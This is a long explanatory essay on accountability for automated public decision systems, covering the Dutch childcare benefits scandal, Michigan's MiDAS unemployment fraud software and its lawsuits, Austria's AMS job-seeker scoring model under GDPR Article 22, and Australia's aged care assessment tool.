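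The courts played a larger part. Some lower courts held that the tax authority should take account of the childcare costs a parent had demonstrably paid, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, overturned their judgments. It also held that the law required parents to repay the whole amount. On 23 October 2019 it abandoned both positions and held that the authority had to weigh the consequences for the parent. Until then, a parent could appeal to the Council and lose because the official had followed the law as the Council interpreted it.

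### The Palmen memo

Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist who coordinated technical advice in the tax authority's benefits division, had identified much of this more than two years earlier. *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), an analysis by staff of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, records that in December 2016 her manager asked her to review the coordination of the matter and to take the initiative where it needed improvement.

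In March 2017 Palmen wrote a memo about CAF-11, an investigation of parents who used one childminding agency. She advised the division to compensate the parents. According to a letter from the Belastingdienst, the tax authority, she also asked how their objections could have sat untouched for two years and why managers had wanted to pursue a further appeal. Managers discussed the memo that month but did not follow its main advice.

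Several investigations later covered the same events, but not all of them received the memo. The finance ministry hired the consultancy PwC to find out why. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021) found that the government's internal auditors had not received the minutes of the managers' meeting, which might have led them to the memo. On 6 March 2020, six days before the auditors published their report, an official commenting on the draft mentioned Palmen's proposal, and a colleague asked for the document. The auditors then saw the memo, which confirmed their findings. An advisory committee examining the benefits system never received it. The ministry did not supply it to the parliamentary inquiry of 2020 either, but the inquiry learned of it anyway and reconstructed in its report what had happened to it.

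The records are so poor that simple concealment is hard to rule out, though it may not be the explanation. A member of parliament asked about messages advising colleagues, in capital letters, not to archive the memo. The Ministerie van Financiën replied in *Antwoorden op vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)* (2021) that PwC had received the messages in March 2021, but that the minister's office had heard of them only in June. No one took minutes when officials and the responsible state secretary, a junior minister, discussed the affair in June 2019. Lists of action points more or less served as the record, according to answers published by the Tweede Kamer.

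### Who was held to account

The parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the following month. In December 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority for its use of nationality. The fine was paid with public money. A second inquiry looked at fraud policy more widely. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

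In May 2020 two state secretaries at the finance ministry reported their own officials' conduct to the Openbaar Ministerie, the Dutch public prosecution service, as suspected offences. One was extortion by an official, which requires the official to demand money knowing that the person does not owe it. In January 2021 the prosecutors found no grounds to suspect extortion, because the officials had applied the rules as the Council of State then interpreted them. They also saw no sign that the officials had deliberately exceeded their powers by stopping payments, since the officials seemed to have believed that this was allowed.

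Parents challenged the decision not to prosecute, but the appeal court in The Hague rejected their complaint in July 2022, van Rij and de Vries (2022) told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*. The court found a reasonable suspicion that the tax authority had discriminated between November 2013 and 2019, when it used a register of suspected fraudsters. But as part of the state, the authority is immune from criminal prosecution. Any discrimination before 2016 was also too old to prosecute, and the parents could not appeal further.

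The trade publication Taxence reported that the immunity extends to officials when the law treats their acts as the state's own. Treating officials' acts this way helps citizens who challenge a benefit decision, but here it protected both the authority and its officials. The court thought the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, but held that even this was not enough to lift the immunity.

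### Compensation and the algorithm register

The state has accepted financial responsibility, but assessing each parent's losses has taken years. By 2026 the government had completed nearly all its individual assessments and was working through claims for additional damages, according to the progress report in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). In September 2026 Sandra Palmen, the state secretary now in charge of compensation, told parliament that SGH, the foundation handling most of these claims, was completing about 300 a month, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). SGH needed to complete at least 675 a month for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

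The next month, the cabinet proposed clearer procedures and deadlines (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). In November a court held the state liable to the children of the mother whose debts went back to 2007, because officials should have considered the children's interests too. The judges stressed that her case was exceptional and that their ruling did not cover all children affected by the scandal.

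Parents have also had trouble getting their own files. In September 2025, staff at the benefits agency warned in an internal memo that parents were not receiving all the relevant documents. According to her ministry, the memo never reached State Secretary Palmen (de Kruif, *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*).

The main proposal for algorithms was greater openness. In 2021 Amnesty International called for a public register detailing every system that public bodies use to help make decisions. It also wanted people to receive an explanation of decisions about them, even when an official had taken part. The government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Such a register lets citizens and journalists discover that a system exists, which parents could not easily do while the risk model was running.

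Finding out who is responsible for a system takes more than the name of an organisation. An entry for the risk classification model could have correctly named the tax authority without identifying who proposed nationality as an indicator, who kept it after the deputy ombudsman's questions, or who decided how many claims to check each month. It would also have left out the strict reading of the law that turned small errors into large debts. When parliament asked for the model's documents in 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën supplied more than seventy but could not guarantee that the set was complete, because staff had not kept most of them in a central archive.

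## Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people guilty of unemployment benefit fraud, penalise them and collect the money, often without an official looking at the case. People accused of fraud obtained contracts, tender documents and sworn testimony by going to court.

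### How MiDAS found fraud

A case began when a former employer objected to someone's claim, or when the software found that a person's benefits conflicted with the wages employers had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread them evenly over its 13 weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's pay over fortnights. Judge Alice Batchelder gave an example in her partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. A woman receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS assigns $100 of those wages to each week of the quarter and treats her January benefits as improper.

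The software then sent the person a questionnaire, by post or through their online account, that did not use the word "fraud". The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information, and the program ignored a "no". The second was why they believed they were entitled to benefits, and none of the eight possible answers was that they qualified for them. The program treated three answers as fraud: "I needed the money" and the two saying that someone else had filed or certified the claim. Four answers describing a mistake led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

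MiDAS also treated a failure to reply as fraud. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The U.S. Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud determinations came from a failure to respond. MiDAS searched records going back six years, so many of these people had long since stopped claiming benefits. Some had moved, and thousands of letters came back as undeliverable.

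The penalty could be four times the benefits, plus interest of 1 per cent a month. In Batchelder's example, $400 of benefits from four years earlier became a debt of $3,232. The notice stated that the person had intentionally misled the agency, but gave no reason. If nobody appealed within 30 days, MiDAS demanded the money and then intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could also take part of the person's wages. State auditors found that the agency had failed to answer more than 90 per cent of calls to the telephone number on its letters.

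### How many findings were wrong

The commonly cited figure that 93 per cent of the automatic findings were wrong comes from a state review that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, had requested. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had re-examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and overturned 20,965.

Some of the plaintiffs attributed this figure to an August 2015 report by Michigan's auditor general, and the Sixth Circuit repeated the attribution in 2019. In March 2021, a second ruling by Lawson, also called *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, noted that these plaintiffs' lawyer had conceded that the state never produced such a report. The plaintiffs had taken the number from news articles.

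The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body, published fuller results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). By then reviewers had examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. They reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the program had decided alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. The fraud allegations from the period concerned 49,910 people.

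A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. Reviewers asked whether the agency had overpaid someone and, if so, whether that person had intended to commit fraud. In most reversed cases, they found an overpayment but no intent. MiDAS could not assess intent.

Among the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement, 72 per cent had begun with averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The Department of Labor had disallowed the use of averages to show that someone worked in a particular week, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Some findings may therefore have been reversed only because an employer did not reply. However, the agency was reviewing its own work and had little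 reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

Investigators may have caught some of the errors, although the cases they received could already have differed from the rest. Even so, the review overturned nearly 10,000 findings that investigators had handled.

### What the files recorded

MiDAS kept a record of who had decided each case. A screen listed the stages, from "created" to "issue closed", with an employee's name beside each change, or the word "batch" if the software had made it. This record helped to test what officials said later. One agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, but her file had "batch" beside the decisive changes, which happened seconds apart and between 8 pm and 1 am.

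An employee's name in a case file did not necessarily mean that a person had made the decision. In the file of another plaintiff, Michelle Davison, employees' names appeared beside all but one of the relevant entries. But employees applied the same "logic trees" as the software, which required a finding of fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. The contractors who had worked on MiDAS argued that human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. The District Court thought this made little difference, since the logic trees determined the result either way.

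Hyon Pak, by contrast, had answered an older and clearer questionnaire, and an employee swore that she had decided his case on the information in front of her. Lawson accepted this and dismissed Pak's claim.

Unlike Australia's deeming provisions, Michigan's statute required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. The District Court held that MiDAS was clearly not such a representative.

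The evidence behind the findings had sometimes disappeared. Some records became unreadable or went missing when the agency replaced its 30-year-old mainframe with MiDAS, according to a Detroit Free Press investigation that Government Technology republished as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. In April 2014 an administrative law judge hearing an appeal threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had accurately reported quitting his job. The agency's representative conceded that he had committed no fraud. Another judge found that MiDAS could not read a form a claimant had faxed in.

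CSG Government Solutions, the consulting firm that managed the project for the agency, also reported in May 2014 that the source documents for older cases were often no longer available. Automatic fraud findings continued for another 15 months.

### The agency and its contractors

Clayton Tierney, the agency's director of technology and modernization, led the MiDAS project. A team under Susan Easton drafted the questionnaires and notices. The drafts then went through the legal department to Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy group, and finally to the agency's director. Steve Arwood was director while the agency developed MiDAS, and Sharon Moffett-Massey succeeded him in April 2014, six months after the system went live.

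CSG, a Chicago consultancy, helped the state write the tender for the software and, from about February 2010, ran the office that oversaw the project. The tender required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and issue a determination when people failed to answer a questionnaire.

CSG also studied how the agency pursued fraud. The agency adopted its recommendation to average earnings when an employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible figures. CSG also wanted staff to be less reluctant to find fraud, and suggested removing some of the questionnaire answers that led to an innocent explanation.

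Other advice from CSG would have protected claimants. It proposed that the form say clearly that it concerned fraud and show how much money was at stake. It also proposed that an examiner review each decision the software recommended, although an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The agency left the warnings off its new form and let the software decide many cases alone.

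The software company FAST Enterprises signed its contract in August 2011. It adapted its tax product GenTax, configured "almost all aspects" of MiDAS, and trained the staff. It agreed to produce templates for the questionnaires and notices and to ensure they met legal requirements for delivery. The agency gave FAST the logic trees to code, and Tierney testified that the agency alone controlled them.

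It is less clear who worded the forms. Shemin Blundell, an agency manager who had worked on the project floor every day, testified that no contractor's employee had any part in it. But Easton said FAST employees belonged to the team responsible, and Tierney said they had helped draft the language.

### The case against the state

Grant Bauserman and other former claimants sued the agency in Michigan's Court of Claims in 2015. The case reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In April 2019 the court allowed it to continue, but only for people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). One of the three named plaintiffs, Karl Williams, had sued too late.

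In July 2022, a four-justice majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* that people could claim damages from the state for breaches of the state constitution. *Michigan*, a guide by the public-interest law firm Institute for Justice, quotes the ruling's two exceptions. A claim fails if the constitution makes another branch of government responsible for enforcing the right, or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy.

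Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and the Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared the settlement and were to get back more than the state had taken from them (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency said about 40,000 people had been falsely accused, but the settlement covered only people who had paid money or lost a tax refund without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, 2023, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*).

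Because the defendant was a state agency, the plaintiffs did not have to prove which official had chosen the rules, whereas the separate federal case depended on that proof.

### How the managers left the Cahoo case

Patti Jo Cahoo received $7,095 in unemployment benefits in 2013. Her former employer said she had quit, and she did not answer the questionnaire. In May 2015 the agency demanded $34,475. She and four others sued in federal court in March 2017, naming 19 agency employees and three companies: FAST, CSG and the software firm SAS Institute. SAS was no longer a defendant by December 2020.

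In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the employees argued that MiDAS had caused the harm. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument, observing that "MiDAS did not create itself". It allowed the due process claim to continue, which alleged that the agency had denied people fair notice and a chance to respond before the state took their property.

Under the federal civil rights statute, though, officials are liable only for their own conduct. Tierney had already left the case in 2018, because the complaint described his role as project manager but alleged no specific act by him. The District Court later wrote that he appeared to have had more responsibility for the project than anyone else at the agency.

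Three more managers left the lawsuit in March 2021. Blundell ran collections and criminal investigations, Doris Mitchell's unit assembled bankruptcy files for the attorney general, and Debra Singleton collected overpayments but had no power to stop collection. The plaintiffs had no evidence that these managers created the rules or forms, or that they knew of widespread errors and ignored them.

Geskey testified that he had advised against the logic trees for finding fraud, and Lawson held that Geskey could not be responsible for rules he had opposed. Geskey remained a defendant because he had helped approve the questionnaires and notices without checking whether they were legally sufficient.

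Lawson divided the claims against Moffett-Massey in a similar way. He did not hold her responsible for the automatic fraud findings, because she had switched them off in August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. But the forms carried her name under the words "authorized by", and she knew that the agency treated a failure to respond as fraud, so a jury could infer that she had approved both the forms and that practice.

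Moffett-Massey and Geskey appealed, relying on qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In June 2023 two of the three Sixth Circuit judges ruled for them. Lawson had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, partly because each claim depended on what notice that person had received. The four remaining plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them, and the state took their money only months or years after sending notices that explained how to appeal. The majority found no precedent clearly establishing that this was unlawful, and did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

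Batchelder would have sent the case to a jury. She believed the harm occurred when the agency found someone guilty and imposed the penalty, so a later chance to appeal could not cure it. The majority agreed with her that using a computer to judge a person's intent made no sense, but said they would have reached the same result if employees had done all the work. Their ruling therefore gives officials little guidance on whether they may automate such findings.

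### What the contracts proved

Private companies do not have qualified immunity, so FAST and CSG remained defendants after the managers no longer were. The District Court rejected their argument that they were not state actors and could not be sued for violating constitutional rights. Their other main argument was that the agency, which made the final decisions, had caused any harm.

Lawson considered causation under two standards. To sue, the plaintiffs needed only to show that their injuries were "fairly traceable" to the companies. In December 2020 he found that they had shown this for FAST, which had built the system. The link to CSG was less clear, because a consultant is not normally responsible when a client freely chooses to follow its advice. But CSG had also managed the project on site and monitored how the system performed.

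To win damages, the plaintiffs would have to show that the harm would not have happened without each company's conduct and that the agency's later actions were foreseeable. In March 2021 Lawson held that a jury could find this for both companies. This time he gave CSG's advice more weight, comparing the firm to a probation officer whose recommendation a judge can be expected to adopt. He treated fully automatic decisions as one of CSG's recommendations, though he had earlier noted that the firm wanted an examiner to review them. The inconsistency may come from the tender, which CSG had helped write and which required decisions without staff.

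Lawson thought FAST had the better argument because it seemed to have had little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had promised that its product would comply with state and federal law, which weakened its claim that legality was solely the agency's concern. FAST also said it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson replied that the good-faith defence protects a company that relies on the law as it stood at the time, and that following a customer's orders is not enough.

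No jury considered these questions because the plaintiffs settled with the contractors and dropped the case in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The rulings therefore show that a vendor can face trial over rules its government customer chose, but not that FAST or CSG was liable.

The documents partly show who set those rules. In its tender, before FAST had the contract, the state asked for decisions to be made without staff. The averaging policy came from CSG's advice, and the agency supplied the logic trees. The court could not establish who at the agency had approved the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud. It inferred Moffett-Massey's approval from her knowledge of the practice, and it could not tell whether Geskey had raised his objections with her, Arwood or both.

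## Austria's job-seeker score

From 2016, Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), developed a statistical model to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work. The estimate would guide how much help the person received. AMS planned to keep a counsellor in every case who could overrule the model, whereas Michigan's software made many fraud findings with no official involved. The courts spent five years considering whether the power to overrule the model was enough to make the decision the counsellor's.

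### How the model sorted people

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), listed the model's ten inputs in its judgment: age group, gender, country group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and how long the AMS had been handling the person's case.

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) reconstructs from official documents how the model combined these inputs. The program added up the weights assigned to a person's characteristics and converted the sum into a probability. It calculated a short-term chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and a long-term chance of at least 180 days within two years.

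People with a short-term chance of 66 per cent or more went into group A, because they would probably find work without much help. Those with a long-term chance of 25 per cent or less went into group C, and everyone else went into group B. The AMS planned to spend most on group B, since in its experience expensive programmes did little for the other two. Group C would still have had access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. The AMS's reasoning may have been wrong, since *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation published by the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for people with low prospects than for those with medium ones.

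Small differences could move someone across a threshold. In an example model published by Synthesis, the company that built the system, being a woman lowered the sum by 0.14. If a man scored 67 per cent in that model, an otherwise identical woman would score about 64 per cent and fall into group B, where she would get more help than he would. Near the lower threshold, the same deduction would reduce a score of 26 per cent to about 23 per cent, and she would get less help than he would.

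It is only partly clear who set these rules. Synthesis wrote that the AMS had chosen the seven-month and two-year periods, but did not explain why. Synthesis also said the thresholds were the ones that best separated people who later found work from those who did not. The AMS said it had set the thresholds so that mistakes would tend to put people in group B, where they would not lose support.

An internal AMS guideline told counsellors to discuss the score with the job seeker, record any disagreement and then choose the group themselves. They were supposed to consider factors the model left out, such as motivation, addiction, debts and housing. But the AMS also wanted counsellors to assess people as quickly as possible so they could handle more cases, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*.

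The score affected advice and training, not anyone's right to unemployment benefit. Austrian law gives nobody a right to a particular course or support plan, so a job seeker put in the wrong group would have had no official decision to appeal against.

### The ban and its first reversal

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if the person explicitly consents, they are necessary for a contract, or a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them.

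The AMS intended to make the model compulsory for counsellors on 1 January 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned it from that date unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis. The authority thought that this kind of profiling required explicit permission in a statute. It also thought the model breached Article 22. It accepted that the guideline gave counsellors the final decision, but nobody outside the AMS could enforce the guideline, and a counsellor might still rely on the score alone.

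The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. In its view, Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human involvement. The authority had warned that shorter consultations would lead counsellors to adopt the scores routinely. The court replied that this concerned whether the AMS followed its own rules, not whether the data processing was lawful. The authority appealed.

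### How a score can be a decision

While the appeal was pending, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar question from Germany. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and supplies the result to banks. It could argue that it made no decision, because the bank chose whether to lend. On 7 December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the court rejected that argument in four steps.

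1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if the decision rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The GDPR does not define "decision", and its preamble uses the word broadly. Calculating a probability about someone can therefore be a decision.
3. SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling, so the processing was solely automated.
4. The bank "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case, so the score itself had a significant effect on the applicant.

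SCHUFA's score was therefore an automated decision, even though the bank acted on it later. The court added that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. Under that reading, applicants could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA because it had made no decision, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The reasoning depends most on the fourth step, which is also the least precise. The court took the bank's behaviour as given and did not say how often or how closely a recipient must follow a score. The German word in the judgment, *maßgeblich*, also seems closer to "decisively" than "strongly".

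Two weeks later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this test to the AMS. The gap in protection was less obvious here, since the AMS produced and used the score and could have explained it to job seekers itself. But the court held that formally separating the score from the counsellor's decision did not take the score outside Article 22. Training and guidelines might show that counsellors did not rely on the score alone, but it could still determine which group a person was placed in.

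The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed with the data protection authority and found that the statute governing the AMS provided a clear enough general legal basis. But the statute did not authorise automated decisions of this kind, so the model's legality might depend on how counsellors used the score. The judges sent the case back because the lower court had made no findings on what else counsellors considered or how much weight it carried.

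### The 2025 ruling

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time after examining the counsellors' role. A personal interview came before every assessment, and counsellors were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score where they disagreed, in PPC Land's translation. They could see an explanation of how the model had classified someone and ask a designated colleague to check the result. The system could not overwrite their corrections. NEGZ's *Nach SCHUFA und AMS-Algorithmus* (2025), a lawyer's presentation on the case, points out that the AMS had also planned to monitor for counsellors who accepted scores routinely.

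These findings mostly concern what the AMS had told counsellors to do and how it would have checked on them. The model never became compulsory, so the court could not examine years of ordinary use. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, AMS head Johannes Kopf said the ban forced the service in autumn 2020 to delete everything it had developed for the model, at a loss of about €2.5 million. The deleted material may have included evidence of how counsellors used the scores during the trial that began in late 2018.

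Kopf said the AMS would not revive the model. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) noted that the data protection authority could still seek an extraordinary appeal.

### The right to an explanation

If a score counts as an automated decision, the person scored also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien, Vienna's administrative court, asked whether the customer was entitled to the data used and to the parts of the algorithm needed to understand the result, even if the company claimed a trade secret.

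The Court of Justice held that the credit agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests. For the AMS model, a useful explanation might be how much a job seeker's score would rise with a different qualification.

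Under this rule, a job seeker could demand such an explanation only if the score was an automated decision. A later Austrian case narrowed the right further. In 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score, and a low score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order because such scores were a decisive factor in how the company treated customers. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling. It held that the lower court had to establish that the score had shaped a specific decision about this man, not just that it could have.

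### Two counsellors with the same figures

Suppose two counsellors, Eder and Winkler, each see 500 job seekers a year and accept the group the model assigns in 490 cases, or 98 per cent. Eder looks at each score for about a minute before deciding. Winkler first holds a full interview about the person's work, health, debts and plans.

Eder clearly draws strongly on the score. Winkler's cases are harder to judge. The interview might have led to the same group without the score, in which case the score made little difference. But the AMS treated the score as the starting point for the interview, so Winkler may have spent it finding reasons to agree. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt such recommendations.

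An agreement rate of 98 per cent does not prove that Winkler deferred to the model, but it is a reason to look more closely. Allhutter and colleagues report that between 80 and 91 per cent of the model's predictions were correct for the groups of job seekers on which Synthesis published figures. No counsellor could have foreseen all the mistakes, but one who asks about debts and motivation, which the model leaves out, would probably disagree with it more than once in fifty cases.

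Under the AMS's rules, a file would show the most about how a decision was made when someone disagreed. If the counsellor accepted the score and the job seeker did not object, Eder's and Winkler's files could look the same, each with a score, a group and a confirmation. Recording how long each case took would show how little time Eder spent, but not whether Winkler's interviews affected the result.

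A better record would include Winkler's own choice of group, entered before the score appeared. The AMS could then see how often Winkler switched to the model's choice. It could also hide the score in a random sample of cases and check whether Winkler's choices matched the model's as often as when the score was visible.

Cases close to a threshold would also help show whether counsellors judge independently. The model puts people with short-term chances of 65 and 67 per cent in different groups, though they are nearly alike. A counsellor who forms an independent view should sometimes disagree with the model in such cases. If Winkler hardly ever does, the interviews probably have little effect on the grouping. Winkler's ten departures are better evidence of independent judgement if most involve borderline scores and the notes include facts the model lacked.

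### Judging a system by its users' habits

The "draws strongly" test has an obvious drawback for agencies, which cannot tell in a single case whether the score or the counsellor decided the outcome. By contrast, a written delegation names the authorised official in advance, and that official keeps the authority even when working quickly. Under the test, an agency could introduce a lawful system and discover months later that overworked staff had turned it into a prohibited one. The Federal Administrative Court's first ruling avoided this uncertainty, but only by letting an agency escape Article 22 with a guideline that its staff might ignore.

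The best reply is that Article 22's test determines only whether the restrictions on automated decisions apply, not who holds the power to decide. Eder and Winkler have the same authority under the AMS's rules. An agency can apply the test without knowing what a counsellor was thinking, because it chooses how long interviews last, when the score appears and how much work an override takes, and it can compare thousands of cases. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles, as the Court of Justice noted in *SCHUFA*, so an agency that has not kept the relevant records has a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt.

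This reply works better for a whole system than for one person. An office's overall figures may be reassuring even if it employs someone like Eder. After the 2026 ruling, a job seeker who wanted Eder's score explained would need a court to find that the score had shaped the decision in their case, and the file might contain no evidence of that.

Parliament could reduce the problem by authorising the automated decision and writing the safeguards into law. According to NEGZ's presentation, a statute containing the AMS's safeguards would also have addressed the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law. Job seekers could then rely on those safeguards without having to prove how closely their counsellor followed the score.

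## Australia's aged care assessment tool

Since 1 November 2025, Australian officials who approve home-care funding for older people have had to accept the level that a computer program calculates. The program is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that assessors across the country use to work out what government-subsidised aged care a person can have. Austria's employment service told its counsellors to depart from its model's score when they disagreed with it. In Australia a person also legally makes the decision, but they cannot depart from the level the program calculates.

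### How the tool sets a funding level

An assessor visits or telephones the older person and records their answers to a questionnaire about health, mobility and circumstances. The questionnaire contains 11 validated clinical instruments, including tests of mobility, memory and depression, and the assessor uses those that fit the person's condition.

The program then works through three layers, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of emails and briefing papers released under freedom of information law. The first layer identifies what the person can do. The second takes account of how well existing help meets the person's needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make the person's case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help. The program then assigns the person to Support at Home, to a more basic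 home support scheme, or to neither. Support at Home pays for care in people's own homes, and the program assigns each person in it one of eight levels of ongoing funding.

A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait. A 91-year-old Melbourne man died during a ten-month wait that followed from his result, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026).

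HelloCare (2025) reported that the department insists the tool is a rule-based process, not artificial intelligence. But according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support each person would need, and these opinions shaped the algorithm's rules. The article points out that experts can disagree, that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate, and that these errors compound when the program combines the instruments. It also notes that no studies have examined how well the combined assessments predict the services people go on to need.

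The department often cites the 22,000 assessments it collected in a 2023 trial when defending the algorithm. Taylor Fry, the consultancy it hired to review that data, mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside funding assessments, possibly with a person still making the final decision. Its brief did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. Taylor Fry also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding.

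### A delegate who has to agree

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, an official called an assessment delegate approves a person's access to services (section 65) and decides the funding level (section 78). The delegate must follow criteria, methods or procedures set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing considers section 81-10 of those rules so prescriptive that no delegate can approve a level of ongoing home support other than the one the program produces. In its talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department gives the example of a level 5 result, which the assessor "will accept".

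Assessors could still use the software's override button to recommend residential care or short-term services such as end-of-life care, but they were not supposed to use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4. If they did, the software would prompt them for a reason. The department planned to monitor these overrides and raise them with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. The organisations had a financial reason to pay attention, since the department had awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year assessment contracts in December 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*.

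At a Senate hearing in 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they could not change the result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, called the delegate "a point of check and balance" who made sure that the assessor had completed the tool properly. She said the decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represented the person.

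Atkinson described the delegate as someone who certifies the evidence. That is hard to reconcile with section 78, under which the delegate decides the funding level. A delegate who believes a man needs level 5 but signs for level 3 has reached one conclusion and issued another. This would fit poorly with the majority's test in *Pintarich*, which required a conclusion reached through a mental process.

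An aged care delegate could not repeat the program's calculation, because the department had not published all of it. On 19 October 2025 an official explained in an email that the Rules spelled out the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. The delegate's position therefore differed from that of a clerk who refuses a pension to someone a year too young. The clerk has no discretion either, but can check the applicant's age against the rule, and nobody doubts that the clerk has made a decision. The omission of the equations also weakens the department's statement to assessors that section 81-10 defined the criteria for each level, since part of the calculation was elsewhere.

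### Who removed the override

Earlier versions of the tool let assessors depart from its result. The department began developing prototypes in 2020 and tested one in 2022 with actors playing older people. Atkinson told the Senate that assessors could override the result during that test. According to HelloCare, the department's guide still explicitly let assessors accept or adjust results in May 2025.

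By mid-October officials were preparing to withdraw that permission. On 14 October Rachel Blackwood, head of the assessment branch, sent her superior Greg Pugh an agreed set of points on override. Officials were still testing example scenarios on 19 and 20 October, and one thought some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out most of this exchange before releasing it, citing the exemption for legal advice for much of the missing text. The new assessment manual was due on 31 October, the day before the Act commenced. In its talking points, the department called the change a clarification based on "clear legal guidance".

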